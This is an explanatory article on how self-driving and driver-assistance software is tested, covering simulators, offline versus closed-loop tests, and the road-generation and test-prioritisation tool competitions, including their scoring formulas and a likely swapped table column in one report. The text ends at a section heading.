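# Benchmarks for testing self-driving and driver-assistance systems: simulators, image perturbations and tool competitions

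## What is tested, and how a simulated driving test works

Automated driving software controls some or all of a car's steering, braking and acceleration. Developers test it on public roads and closed tracks, but most research that lets the software drive uses simulators. The usual reason is that testing in a real environment is expensive, slow and often dangerous (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021, *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*).

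Researchers compare and stress-test this driving software, called the *system under test*, in three main ways. Tool competitions compare *testing tools*, which are programs that create, select or order driving tests, by how well they expose failures. Leaderboards rank driving systems by how well they handle simulated traffic. Perturbation experiments degrade the camera image, for example with noise, blur or fog, and measure how much worse the software performs.

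### Driver assistance and automated driving

The consequences of a software error depend on whether a person is watching the road. The usual terms for this come from SAE International, an engineering standards body, whose *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels of driving automation. The table follows the plain wording of PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout for the public.

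| Level | What the feature does | Who drives | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or helps for a moment | The person | Automatic emergency braking |
| 1 | Steers, or controls speed | The person | Lane centering or adaptive cruise control |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | The person | Both of these at the same time |
| 3 | Drives under limited conditions | The system, until it requests a takeover | Traffic jam chauffeur |
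| 4 | Drives under limited conditions, with no takeover | The system | Local driverless taxi |
| 5 | Drives under all conditions | The system | As Level 4, but everywhere |

Levels 0 to 2 are driver assistance: the person is still driving, even with both feet off the pedals, and must supervise the software constantly. Automated driving starts at Level 3. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, states that every vehicle on sale in the United States needs its driver's full attention at all times. Driverless taxis are Level 4, which private buyers cannot get.

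A level describes how the driver and the system divide the driving tasks, so a high level doesn't prove that a car drives well. In SAE International's example, a driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver. The level applies to the feature in use, so the same car can operate at Level 2 on a motorway and at Level 0 a minute later.

Many of the systems in tool competitions and perturbation experiments are *lane-keeping systems*, which steer a car so that it stays in its lane. Despite their name, they are closer to lane centering than to momentary lane-keeping assistance, because they steer continuously. Momentary assistance only nudges a drifting car back, and SAE International leaves it outside its automation levels. In *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco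 (2025) class their system, which also controls speed, as Level 2, although their simulated tests have no human supervisor. A failure in such a test marks a point where an attentive driver would have had to step in, whether or not the car crashed.

### End-to-end and modular systems

Driving software also differs in how it turns sensor data into commands. An end-to-end system does the whole job in one neural network. DAVE-2, an example that recurs throughout the testing literature, was built at Nvidia by Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) and is described in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*. It takes an image from a single front-facing camera and outputs a steering command, 1/*r*, where *r* is the turning radius in metres. Zero means straight ahead, and left and right turns have opposite signs. The network has a fixed layer that normalises the image, five convolutional layers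 that extract visual features, and three fully connected layers that act roughly as the steering controller. This division is only approximate because training the whole network at once leaves no clean border between extracting features and steering.

DAVE-2 has about 250,000 parameters, which is very small by current standards. A recent Nvidia driving model has 10 billion, 40,000 times as many, according to S&P Global's *Tier IV accelerates autonomous driving collaboration with Nvidia using Alpamayo and Cosmos*.

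DAVE-2 learned to steer by matching human drivers, without being programmed to look for lane markings. The team had recorded about 72 hours of human driving by March 2016. Good driving contains few examples of a car that has strayed and needs to get back, and a network trained without such examples slowly drifts off the road. The team therefore added images from two side-mounted cameras, plus artificially shifted and rotated ones, and labelled each with the steering that would return the car to its proper position in two seconds.

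The name DAVE-2 now covers a family of networks. The version in *SBFT Tool Competition 2023* (Biagiola, Peltomäki and colleagues, 2023) has three convolutional and five fully connected layers, and was trained on the driving of a program that followed the centre of a simulated lane. Lambertenghi and colleagues' version has the same layer counts but outputs throttle as well as steering. A result for "DAVE-2" therefore applies to one particular trained network and may not hold for the car that Nvidia drove in New Jersey.

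A modular system splits the work into parts that engineers can build and check separately. Autoware, a large open-source driving stack, is one example. Its *Architecture 1.0* divides the stack into sensing, map, localisation, perception, planning, control and the vehicle interface. Localisation estimates where the car is, and perception detects and tracks objects, obstacles and traffic lights. Planning computes a route and a trajectory, and control issues the commands that make the car follow that trajectory.

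Modular software can still contain neural networks. Many of Autoware's perception modules, such as its lidar object detectors, use learned models. Version 2.0, released on 2 November 2026 according to the Autoware Foundation's *Newsroom*, adds learned planning. One planner is a network that proposes trajectories from the car's position, the map, the route, the tracked objects and the state of the traffic lights. Users have to switch it on, and the rule-based stack remains the default.

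Autoware's *Autonomous driving stack architecture* describes the drawbacks of each design. Hand-coded stacks can be robust in known situations but have trouble with unfamiliar ones and with manoeuvres that drivers negotiate with each other, such as merging. A single network can learn these from human driving, but it is hard to debug and validate because it contains no explicit description of the scene for an engineer to inspect. In a modular stack, a tester can investigate whether the car missed an obstacle or detected it but planned badly. This is harder with DAVE-2, where the tester can see the input image and the steering command but little of the processing between them.

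BeamNG.AI, the driver supplied with the BeamNG.tech simulator, is a rule-based program that fits neither description well. It has the geometry of the entire road before the run begins, and it plans a path that keeps the car as close as possible to the speed limit and, as far as possible, inside its lane. It has no perception problem to solve, so testing it covers only planning and vehicle handling.

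### From a list of points to a verdict

In the 2023 tool competition at SBFT, a workshop on automatic test generation, the testing tool created each simulated test by listing points on a flat map of 200 by 200 metres. The competition software joined the points into a road using cubic splines, smooth curves that pass through every point, with the first point as the start and the last as the goal. It then rejected any road that crossed itself, bent too sharply or ran off the map.

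The simulator builds each remaining road with two lanes, level ground and grass on either side, always on a sunny day. The system under test has to drive from start to goal in the right-hand lane. With DAVE-2, the simulated camera takes an image, the network returns a steering angle, the physics engine moves the car a little, and the cycle repeats from the new position. When the drive ends, the tool receives the result and can use it to design its next road.

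The *oracle* is the rule that decides whether a test passed or failed. In this competition, it records an *out-of-bounds failure* when the share of the car outside the lane exceeds a set *tolerance*. Biagiola and colleagues set the tolerance to 0.85 for BeamNG.AI and 0.1 for DAVE-2, so a car with a third of its body outside the lane would pass under the BeamNG.AI setting and fail under the DAVE-2 setting.

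Other studies define failure differently. Bojarski and colleagues counted a failure when the car was more than one metre from the lane centre, while Ul Haq and colleagues set the limit at 1.5 metres. Lambertenghi and colleagues also fail a car that has not finished within 200 seconds, which catches systems that stay in their lane by barely moving. Failure counts from two studies cannot be compared without first checking what each counted as a failure.

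### What the simulators provide

A simulator supplies the physics that moves the car and, for systems with a camera, the images. Four names come up repeatedly.

BeamNG.tech uses soft-body physics. It models a vehicle as a set of nodes and deformable beams, and the behaviour of these parts determines how the whole car behaves, including its suspension and load distribution. By default, it updates the physics 2,000 times per second. BeamNG's *Sensors* lists a camera with colour, depth and semantic output, as well as lidar and radar.

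The Udacity simulator runs on the Unity game engine with Nvidia's PhysX, which treats objects as rigid bodies. It produces images of 240 by 320 pixels 20 times a second and can show night, rain, snow and fog.

Donkey Car is also built on Unity and simulates a real 1:16-scale radio-controlled car, so researchers can run the same software on the physical car. It produces images of the same size at 30 per second and does not simulate weather.

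A test in traffic requires dynamic models of vehicles, with their sensors and cameras, as well as models of people, road types and weather. Ul Haq and colleagues list CARLA, which is open source, among the simulators that combine these.

Which of these features matter depends on the system under test. Blurring the camera image can affect DAVE-2, which relies entirely on that image, but not BeamNG.AI, which plans from the road's geometry.

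### Offline and closed-loop tests

Not every test lets the software drive. In an *offline test* the system receives recorded images, and the tester compares each output with the correct one. For steering, a common score is the mean absolute error,

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\theta_i - \hat{\theta}_i\right|,$$

where $\theta_i$ is the recorded steering angle for image $i$, $\hat{\theta}_i$ is the system's prediction and $n$ is the number of images. Whatever the system predicts, the next image stays the same. In a *closed-loop test*, which many papers call online testing, each command moves the car and so changes the next image.

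A small calculation shows why the distinction matters. Suppose a car with a wheelbase of 2.7 metres follows a straight road at 36 km/h, its camera delivers 20 images a second, and the software turns the front wheels 0.2 degrees too far to the left at every image. For small angles the sideways offset is roughly

$$y \approx \frac{\delta\, d^2}{2L},$$

with $\delta$ the steering error in radians, $d$ the distance driven and $L$ the wheelbase. After one second the car is 6 centimetres off its line, and after two seconds 26. After four seconds it is just over a metre off, a failure by Bojarski and colleagues' rule, and after five seconds 1.6 metres, a failure by that of Ul Haq and colleagues. An offline test on the same hundred images would report an error of 0.2 degrees throughout, no worse at the end than at the beginning.

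The direction of the errors also matters. If the software had alternated between errors of 0.2 degrees to the left and to the right, the car would have stayed almost on its line, but the mean absolute error would have been the same. A real system can also notice that it is off-centre and steer back, a skill that Nvidia's added training images were meant to teach DAVE-2. Offline tests on ordinary human driving seldom examine this skill, because the recorded car seldom drifts far off-centre. *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports running both kinds of test on the same steering networks and finding that small errors added up to lane departures that were not reflected in the offline scores.

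Closed-loop testing can use recorded road video instead of an artificial world. Bojarski and colleagues built a simulator that showed the network a video frame, fed the resulting steering command into a model of the car's motion, and then warped the next frame to match the view from the car's new position. If the car ended up more than a metre from the lane centre, the simulator counted a human intervention and put the car back. The warping treats everything below the horizon as flat ground, which distorts other cars, poles and trees.

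The main argument for offline tests is that they take less time than simulation. Ul Haq and colleagues needed about 350 hours to simulate a little over 700 scenarios, or roughly half an hour each.

### Ranking tools and ranking drivers

A benchmark can rank testing tools or driving systems, and a high score means something different in each case. In the SBFT competition, every tool tests the same two driving systems, BeamNG.AI and DAVE-2, and earns a higher score for making them leave the lane in more varied ways. *ICST Tool Competition 2026* (Aryan, Starace and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which the tools put tests that had already been run into a better order, and no car drove during the evaluation.

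A winning tool is therefore good at finding failures in the drivers it was given, but its results don't show whether another car is safe. Failure counts are a poor guide to safety even for the drivers in the competition. The 2023 tools made BeamNG.AI fail more often than DAVE-2, but BeamNG.AI had a speed limit of 70 km/h and DAVE-2 had a limit of 25 km/h. Biagiola and Klikovits (2024) kept both the speeds and the unequal tolerances in *SBFT Tool Competition 2024*. It is just as hard to interpret a result with no failures, since the driver may be good or the search may be bad.

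To rank driving systems, one holds the tests fixed and changes the driver, so that failures now lower the score. Bojarski and colleagues' measure of autonomy is an early example. They assumed that each human intervention would take six seconds and computed the share of the drive that remained:

$$\text{autonomy} = \left(1 - \frac{\text{interventions} \times 6\ \text{s}}{\text{elapsed time in s}}\right)\times 100.$$

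Ten interventions in 600 seconds give a score of 90%. This score measures the driver's performance, so it is more relevant to safety than any tool's ranking. However, every intervention counts as six seconds, whether the car was drifting towards an empty verge or into oncoming traffic.

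## Competitions to generate roads that make a car leave its lane

In 2021 the workshop on Search-Based Software Testing (SBST) began a competition for tools that test cyber-physical systems, which are machines controlled by software. Entrants submitted programs that design virtual roads for a simulated car, and a program did well if its roads made the car leave its lane in many different ways. The workshop later changed its name to Search-Based and Fuzz Testing (SBFT).

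| Year | Entries | Speed limit and tolerance | Time per run | Leading tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 5 | BeamNG.AI: no limit and 0.95, or 70 km/h and 0.85 | 5 hours, or 2 hours | No ranking |
| 2022 | 6 | BeamNG.AI: 70 km/h and 0.85; DAVE-2: 35 km/h and 0.10 | 1 hour to design roads, 2 hours to drive them | AmbieGen, WOGAN, FreneticV |
| 2023 | 6 | BeamNG.AI: 70 km/h and 0.85; DAVE-2: 25 km/h and 0.10 | 3 hours | CRAG, RIGAA, WOGAN |
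| 2024 | 3 | As in 2023 | 3 hours | CRAG, AmbieGenVAE, OptAngle |

*SBST Tool Competition 2021* (Panichella, Gambi and colleagues, 2021) used BeamNG.AI as the only driver and did not rank the entries, as the team behind one entry confirms in *Frenetic algorithm excels at SBST Competition!*. *SBST Tool Competition 2022* (Gambi, Jahangirova and colleagues, 2022) added DAVE-2 as a second driver and a formula for choosing a winner.

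Entries fell from six to three in 2024, which Biagiola and Klikovits attribute to a similar new track for drones. It is unclear whether the road-generation track ran again in 2025 or 2026. The self-driving competition at ICST 2026 set a different task, putting existing tests in a better order.

### The task and the rules for roads

The driving task and the rules for valid roads stayed the same throughout. Roads that cross themselves, leave the map or bend too sharply are not simulated and do not count as failures, so a tool cannot win by generating undrivable roads. A tool can easily break the map rule by accident, because the curve between two points can extend past the edge of the map even when both points are inside it.

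In *Wasserstein Generative Adversarial Networks for Online Test Generation for Cyber Physical Systems*, Peltomäki, Spencer and Porres (2022) generated 5,000 roads, each through six random points, and estimated that only 0.36% of such roads are valid. When they instead described each road by five curvature values (curvature is one divided by the radius of the bend), the valid share rose to 48%. This helps explain why the leading tools work with curvatures or angles and convert them to points only at the end.

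Because the searches involve chance, the organisers repeated each run five to ten times and averaged the results. Entrants could practise on the drivers, but from 2022 the organisers did not disclose the final settings.

### How the tools search for roads

A search tool needs a number for how close each drive came to failure, because most drives don't fail and a plain pass or fail would give the tool little to work with. Common choices are the largest share of the car that left the lane and the largest distance between the car and the lane centre. Neither changes smoothly with the shape of the road. Peltomäki and colleagues show two roads that look almost the same, but at the worst moment 26% of the car was outside the lane on one and 99% on the other.

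**Frenetic**, from the 2021 edition, is a genetic algorithm that stores each road as a series of curvatures. It keeps a population of roads, alters and recombines them, and favours those on which the car strayed furthest from the lane centre. Peltomäki and colleagues highlight that it treats passing and failing roads differently. It changes roads the car handled well to explore new shapes, but when roads cause a failure, it mirrors them, reverses them, or cuts them in half and swaps the halves. If a left-hand bend throws the car out of its lane, the right-hand version probably will too, so one failure quickly leads to several more.

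This worked well in 2021. Frenetic and GABExploit, one configuration of a rival tool described by Klück, Klampfl and Wotawa (2021) in *GABezier at the SBST 2021 Tool Competition*, each caused at least ten times as many failures as any other entry. GABExploit caused more than 120 failures in some runs and none in others. Frenetic was consistent, but over a quarter of its roads were invalid, mostly because of sharp turns. *Diversity-guided Search Exploration for Self-driving Cars Test Generation through Frenet Space Encoding* (2024) criticises Frenetic for its invalid roads, putting the valid share at only about half, and also objects to the distance it tries to maximise. Even so, two of the 2022 entries extended Frenetic, and Klikovits, Castellano and colleagues (2023) released its method as a general library, described in *Frenetic-lib*.

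**AmbieGen**, the 2022 winner, was developed from a 2021 entry called Swat, which joined straights and turns at random using a Markov chain, in which the odds for each segment depend only on the segment before it. About 96% of Swat's roads were valid, the highest share that year, but it found few failures. *SWAT tool at SBST* (2021) describes the planned fix, a genetic algorithm with separate goals for the variety of the roads and for the car's departure from its expected path.

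Humeniuk, Antoniol and Khomh (2022) entered AmbieGen, which runs a two-goal search of this kind using an established algorithm called NSGA-II. The algorithm prefers a road if no other road is at least as good on both goals and better on at least one, so an unusual road can survive even when other roads are better at causing failures. NSGA-II does not guarantee success, though. According to *SBST Deeper ADAS Test Generator* (2021), the 2021 entry Deeper also used it, but aimed for a large distance from the lane centre and a short road. Deeper found few failures, and they were similar to one another.

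In *AmbieGenVAE at the SBFT 2024 Tool Competition*, Humeniuk and Khomh (2024) added a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a road into a short code and can turn the code back into a road. They trained it on varied, valid roads and then searched among the codes. About 97% of the resulting roads were valid.

**WOGAN** has almost no built-in knowledge of roads. It starts by testing 60 random roads, about a fifth of the tests that fit in the time limit. Each road is roughly 75 metres long and is defined by five curvature values at 15-metre intervals. WOGAN then trains two models on the results. The analyser learns to predict, from the curvatures alone, how much of the car will leave the lane. The generator learns to produce roads like the tested ones with the worst results. It is trained with a second network, the critic, which learns to distinguish generated roads from the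 real examples.

WOGAN then works in a loop. The generator produces roads until one is valid and the analyser predicts a score for it above a threshold, which drops by 5% with each valid candidate. WOGAN runs that road in the simulator, adds the result to its data and retrains. Because the analyser predicts scores, WOGAN doesn't have to run the rejected roads in the slow simulator. According to *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems* (2024), WOGAN still used five curvature values in 2023.

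Peltomäki and colleagues compared WOGAN with random roads and a modified Frenetic on BeamNG.AI without a speed limit, running each 20 times for two hours. Random roads caused 8.7 failures per run out of 338 drives, Frenetic 21.5 out of 201, and WOGAN 31.3 out of 254. WOGAN's failing roads were more alike, with a median distance between them of 11.5, against 16.4 for random roads and 16.9 for Frenetic's. The comparison of failure counts slightly favours WOGAN, because Frenetic's longer roads take longer to simulate.

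WOGAN did much worse against DAVE-2 in 2022, with 3.1 failures per run compared with AmbieGen's 15.3. The WOGAN team's paper, *WOGAN at the SBST 2022 CPS Tool Competition* (Peltomäki, Spencer and Porres, 2022), attributes this to DAVE-2 often keeping the whole car in its lane, so that many different roads scored at or near zero and the networks had little to learn from. The distance to the edge of the lane would still have varied between those drives.

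**CRAG**, by Paolo Arcaini and Ahmet Cetinkaya, won in 2023 and 2024. It uses combinatorial testing, working systematically through combinations of a few parameters that determine the lengths and curvatures of a road's parts. One combination might be a long straight followed by a short, tight left-hand bend, and CRAG would then search for particular roads that fit it. Moving through the combinations should keep it from spending a whole run on variants of one road that made the car leave its lane.

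**OptAngle**, new in 2024, represents a road as a chain of fixed-size segments and searches over the angles between them (Babikian and Varro, 2024, *OptAngle at the SBFT 2024 Tool Competition*). It is designed to produce valid roads, failures and variety. It did the first two better than any other tool on BeamNG.AI but came last for variety.

### Counting failures or rewarding variety

The organisers never ranked tools by failures alone. They argue that similar failures probably expose the same problem again and waste simulation time. Peltomäki and colleagues also hypothesise that varied failures should make it easier to find the root cause. It is hard to decide when two failures are different, and every edition except 2021's changed the previous edition's criterion.

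Panichella and colleagues cut out the 60 metres of road around each failure, 30 on either side, and calculated

$$\text{sparseness} = \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{i \in F}\max_{j \in F} d(i,j),$$

where $F$ is the set of failures and $d$ measures how much editing turns one piece of road into the other. Each failure is thus compared only with the one least like it.

Sparseness can give odd results. A tool that finds 99 identical failures and one at a distance of 10 from them has a sparseness of 10, the same as a tool that finds just two failures at that distance. If the second tool then finds a third failure halfway between its two, at a distance of 5 from each, its sparseness falls to 8.3.

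Gambi and colleagues used a *feature map* instead. They described each failure by the number of compass directions the road covered and by how much the car's steering angle varied. They split the range of each feature into ten intervals, giving a grid of 100 cells. A tool's coverage is the number of cells it filled divided by the number filled by all the tools together. Frenetic gains less from mirroring roads on this map, because a mirrored bend covers about as many directions as the original and is likely to land in the same cell or a nearby one.

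The 2022 score combined this coverage with speed and validity:

$$\text{score} = 0.6\,D + 0.2\,E + 0.2\,V,$$

where $D$ is coverage, $E$ is how fast the tool generated tests, scaled between the slowest and fastest runs, and $V$ is the share of valid roads. On BeamNG.AI, WOGAN caused 330 failures per run and AmbieGen only 90, but AmbieGen's filled 58% of the cells and WOGAN's 46%. AmbieGen got the higher score, 0.544 to 0.514.

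The formula heavily rewarded things other than finding failures. EvoMBT, a tool that derives roads from a model of states and transitions, scored 0.200 on DAVE-2 with a diversity score of zero, because all its roads were valid. AdaFrenetic found failures there but scored only 0.044. WOGAN came second because of its speed. Speed was scored relative to the other tools, and WOGAN was so much faster that its rivals got almost no points for it. On diversity points alone, summed over both drivers, FreneticV would have come second with 0.347 and WOGAN third with 0.304.

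WOGAN's own team disputed the credit given for valid roads. They pointed out that any tool could get a perfect validity score, without searching any better, by running the competition's road checker before submitting each road. The 2023 organisers dropped both speed and validity from the score.

### The 2023 feature map and its swapped columns

In 2023 Biagiola and colleagues extended the map to four features. Two describe the road: the directions it covers and its maximum curvature. The other two describe the drive: the variation in steering angle and the car's average position in the lane. With ten intervals each, the map has $10^4$, or 10,000, cells. A tool's score for one run is

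$$\frac{|C_i|}{|C_A|},$$

where $C_i$ is the set of cells that the tool filled in run $i$, and $C_A$ is the set that all the tools filled in all their runs on the same driver. The final score adds the averages for the two drivers.

CRAG won clearly, but the published coverage figures are inconsistent with the published failure counts. The table shows both, with the coverage columns labelled as in the competition report.

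| Tool | Failures per run, BeamNG.AI | Failures per run, DAVE-2 | Coverage labelled BeamNG.AI | Coverage labelled DAVE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG | 43.3 | 6.0 | 0.085 | 0.138 |
| RIGAA | 30.3 | 4.2 | 0.059 | 0.091 |
| WOGAN | 22.8 | 0.4 | 0.006 | 0.064 |
| EvoMBT | 13.5 | 1.4 | 0.020 | 0.043 |
| RoadSign | 1.8 | 2.4 | 0.034 | 0.006 |
| Spirale | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.003 | 0.003 |

The table's DAVE-2 figures for WOGAN and RoadSign, as labelled, are inconsistent. WOGAN is listed as covering 0.064 of the cells per run with an average of 0.4 failures. Each failure fills at most one cell, so there were at most six filled cells in total (0.4 ÷ 0.064 = 6.25). RoadSign caused 12 failures in its five DAVE-2 runs, so it must have filled at least one cell in at least one run. That is an average of at least 0.2 cells per run, or about 0.033 of six, but the table gives 0.006.

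The column labels BeamNG.AI and DAVE-2 are almost certainly swapped. Dividing each tool's DAVE-2 failures by 71 reproduces all six figures in the column labelled BeamNG.AI, to the third decimal. In the report's plots, the scale for DAVE-2 coverage has marks only up to 0.10, which is too low for an average of 0.138. The swap doesn't affect the ranking, because the final score is a sum, but it does affect Biagiola and colleagues' explanation of WOGAN's third place. They credit its performance on DAVE-2, where it caused two failures in five runs, but its points came from BeamNG.AI.

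The six tools caused 73 DAVE-2 failures between them, which filled 71 of the map's 10,000 cells, so the coverage score added little to the failure count. Biagiola and colleagues noticed that coverage and counts followed a similar trend and took it as a sign that the failures were quite diverse. It could equally mean that the map has too many cells for 73 failures, and that almost any two would have counted as different.

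### Why 167 failures lost to 41

For 2024 Biagiola and Klikovits kept the map and added a coarser measure. They pooled every failure on a given driver, reduced the four features to two dimensions, and sorted the failures into clusters with K-means, a standard grouping algorithm. A statistical test of how well the groups separate set the number of clusters, $K$. Each tool then received a score for the share of clusters it reached and another for *entropy*, which measures how evenly its failures are spread:

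$$H = -\frac{1}{\log_2 K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} p_j \log_2 p_j,$$

where $p_j$ is the share of the tool's failures in cluster $j$. If a tool has 40 failures and there are four clusters, ten failures in each give an entropy of 1. With 37 in one cluster and one in each of the others, the tool still reaches every cluster, but its entropy drops to 0.25.

The diversity score for each driver is

$$\text{Div} = 0.5\,FM + 0.25\,C_{\text{cov}} + 0.25\,C_{\text{ent}},$$

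with $FM$ for coverage of the feature map, $C_{\text{cov}}$ for coverage of the clusters and $C_{\text{ent}}$ for entropy. For CRAG on BeamNG.AI, this gives 0.5 × 0.11 + 0.25 × 0.24 + 0.25 × 0.68 = 0.285, which the organisers round to 0.29. The final score is the average over both drivers.

| Tool and driver | Failures per run | FM | Cluster coverage | Entropy | Div |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG, BeamNG.AI | 41.2 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.29 |
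| AmbieGenVAE, BeamNG.AI | 48.8 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| OptAngle, BeamNG.AI | 167.2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| CRAG, DAVE-2 | 16.8 | 0.14 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |
| AmbieGenVAE, DAVE-2 | 2.3 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| OptAngle, DAVE-2 | 3.0 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

OptAngle caused four times as many BeamNG.AI failures as CRAG but covered less than half as much of the map. Per failure, CRAG covered roughly nine times as much. OptAngle evidently kept generating one kind of road that BeamNG.AI handles badly. All three measures show this, so OptAngle's low rank on BeamNG.AI doesn't depend on the weights in the formula.

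CRAG won because of its results on DAVE-2, where it caused more than five times as many failures as either AmbieGenVAE or OptAngle. On BeamNG.AI, it was narrowly behind AmbieGenVAE. The final scores were 0.41 for CRAG, 0.24 for AmbieGenVAE and 0.13 for OptAngle.

The cluster scores also gave DAVE-2 more influence than the equal weighting suggests. AmbieGenVAE averaged 2.3 failures on DAVE-2 and reached 0.35 of the clusters, so DAVE-2 had at most six clusters. BeamNG.AI must have had dozens, because with fewer, a tool that reached only a quarter of them could not have an entropy of 0.70. Reaching one more cluster therefore raised a tool's score far more on DAVE-2 than on BeamNG.AI. This gave a large advantage to any tool that was good at finding the rarer DAVE-2 failures, however it did on BeamNG.AI.

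### Do varied roads produce varied driving?

All these scores are based on the assumption that differences between roads affect how the car drives. Klikovits, Cetinkaya and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Does Road Diversity Really Matter in Testing Automated Driving Systems?* that nobody seemed to have tested this. Their paper is a registered report, a study plan that researchers commit to before they analyse the data.

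The team planned to use more than 97,000 roads from the 2022 competition, with records of how BeamNG.AI or DAVE-2 had driven them. Some roads were random and the rest came from AmbieGen, WOGAN and Frenetic. They would draw random sets of 10, 20, 50 and 100 roads and measure the variety of each set in 47 ways. They would also measure the variety of the driving, using the mean, minimum, maximum and standard deviation of the car's speed, acceleration, braking, steering and lane position on each drive. Each drive is then described by 20 numbers, and the distance between two drives' numbers shows how differently the car behaved on the two roads. If road variety is a useful stand-in for driving variety, the two should rise and fall together.

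In *Does road diversity really matter in testing automated driving systems?*, Klikovits, Riccio and colleagues (2026) extended the list to 53 measures and found a strong correlation between variety in the roads and variety in the driving. The feature map had the highest correlation, 0.95, and took very little time to compute. The result held for sets with roads of different lengths.

This is good evidence for the organisers' choice of a feature map over the 2021 sparseness measure, but it doesn't settle whether variety should outrank the number of failures. A car can behave very differently on two roads and pass both, and two different-looking failures can have the same cause. Nearly identical roads can also have very different outcomes, as the two mentioned earlier did. Settling the question would require tracing the failures to faults in the driving software and counting the faults, which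 none of the four competition reports does. Until someone does, the diversity scores are a reasonable guess at how many separate problems a tool has found.

### What the results say about the drivers

The same tables are a poor basis for comparing BeamNG.AI with DAVE-2, because the two drivers had different speed limits and tolerances.

The sideways grip a car needs in a bend grows with the square of its speed, so it needs almost eight times as much at 70 km/h as at 25 km/h. The tightest bend WOGAN can specify has a radius of about 14 metres. Taking it at 25 km/h requires a sideways acceleration of about a third of gravity, which an ordinary car can manage. Taking it at 70 km/h would require 2.7 times gravity, so BeamNG.AI has to brake in time, whereas DAVE-2 does not need to brake at its speed limit of 25 km/h.

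DAVE-2 is held to a stricter tolerance than BeamNG.AI. If a car 1.8 metres wide drifts sideways while staying parallel to the lane, DAVE-2 fails once 18 centimetres of the car are over the line, while BeamNG.AI fails only at 1.53 metres, when the car is almost entirely out of its lane. Gambi and colleagues chose the stricter rule for DAVE-2 because its low speed made failures harder to cause, but nobody has shown that the rule offsets the effect of the lower speed.

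The choice of tool affects the results just as much. In 2024, BeamNG.AI failed on about 14% of the valid roads CRAG generated, and DAVE-2 failed on about 8%. With OptAngle, the figures were 46% and 1%. CRAG's results alone would therefore suggest a much smaller difference between the two drivers than OptAngle's would.

Even results for the same driver can't be compared directly across years. CRAG caused 6.0 DAVE-2 failures per run in 2023 and 16.8 in 2024 with the same set-up, probably because CRAG's team had improved the tool. BeamNG.AI failed on 29% of WOGAN's valid roads in 2022 and 6% in 2023, with the same speed limit and tolerance. However, the organisers had moved to a newer version of the simulator and WOGAN had also changed, so the drop doesn't prove that BeamNG.AI had become a better driver.

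Each failure shows only that the driver, at the speed tested, left its lane by more than the tolerance on a particular valid road. For BeamNG.AI, this points to a fault in planning or vehicle control. DAVE-2's failures may reflect its training data, because the organisers discarded any image in which the car had left its lane, so the network had few examples of how to recover. Every road was flat, sunny and empty, so even a driver with no failures would be untested on hills, in rain or among other traffic.

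## Competitions to select or order tests that have already been run

A generation tool has to simulate a drive on every road it tries. Teams that maintain driving software also need to rerun old tests after each change to check that nothing has broken, which is called *regression testing*. *Single and Multi-objective Test Cases Prioritization for Self-driving Cars in Virtual Environments* (2021) reports that simulated driving tests are too resource-intensive and too numerous to run often in the time available. A team can run only some of the tests (*test selection*), or run the tests most likely to fail first (*test prioritisation*) so that it finds most failures even if time runs out.

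In *ICST Tool Competition 2025*, Birchler, Klikovits and colleagues (2025) call cost the greatest limiting factor in simulator-based testing. They organised a test selection competition at ICST, a software testing conference, and SBFT held one on the same task a few weeks later. In 2026 both venues switched to test prioritisation. Under the rules in ICST and SBFT's *Competition Overview*, entrants could choose either venue and competed only against the other tools there.

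| Edition | Task | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| ICST 2025 | Selection | ITS4SDC, DRVN, Graph Selector, CertiFail, DETOUR |
| SBFT 2025 | Selection | RoadGeom Transformer |
| ICST 2026 | Prioritisation | RoadFury, EagleSemble, RTE4SDC, KSERESNET |
| SBFT 2026 | Prioritisation | ITEP4SDC |

### Why no car has to drive

All four editions use tests with known results. *SensoDat* (Birchler, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2024) presents the dataset behind the ICST editions and SBFT 2026. It contains 32,580 roads that a simulated car has already driven, with a verdict for each and readings from 81 simulated sensors. The roads come from AmbieGen, Frenetic and its extension FreneticV, and are grouped into 36 suites of 47 to 973 tests. The dataset is public, so researchers can evaluate a testing tool without a simulator.

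Reusing recorded test results saves a lot of time. In the 2026 competition, randomly ordered suites averaging 105 tests took an average of 5,781 seconds to reach their last failure, which implies about 55 seconds per test. At that rate, driving all 32,580 roads again would take roughly 500 hours.

The car failed on 12,654 of the roads, or 39%. Birchler and colleagues set the tolerance to 0.5 to get a fairly even split between passes and failures, but the speed probably affects the split more. According to Güllü, Shah and Pfahl (2025), in *An LSTM-based Test Selection Method for Self-Driving Cars*, the ICST 2025 competition used a maximum speed of 120 km/h and a moderately aggressive setting for the driver, BeamNG.AI. When Güllü and colleagues used these settings on their own roads, changing the tolerance between 0.2 and 1 did not change the verdicts, apparently because a car that was a fifth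 of the way off the road kept sliding.

Each tool runs in a Docker container, a sealed package containing a program and everything it needs, so entrants can use any programming language. The slides by Prakash, Birchler and colleagues, in *SBFT/ICST Tool Competition*, describe the fixed interface. The organisers' evaluator first sends the tool some example roads with their verdicts, in the initialisation phase. It then sends the roads to prioritise, each with an identifier and a list of x and y coordinates, and the tool returns the identifiers in its preferred order. The tool doesn't receive the car's speed, the driver's settings or the length of the drive. The evaluator looks up the stored verdicts and calculates the score.

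In the competition, a tool has to predict from the shape of a road what BeamNG.AI did on it. The driving software has not changed since that run, unlike in ordinary regression testing, where the team wants to know which old tests will fail after a change. BeamNG.AI uses no camera, so the results don't measure vision-based driving, which the organisers give as the competition's subject.

### From road points to a predicted failure

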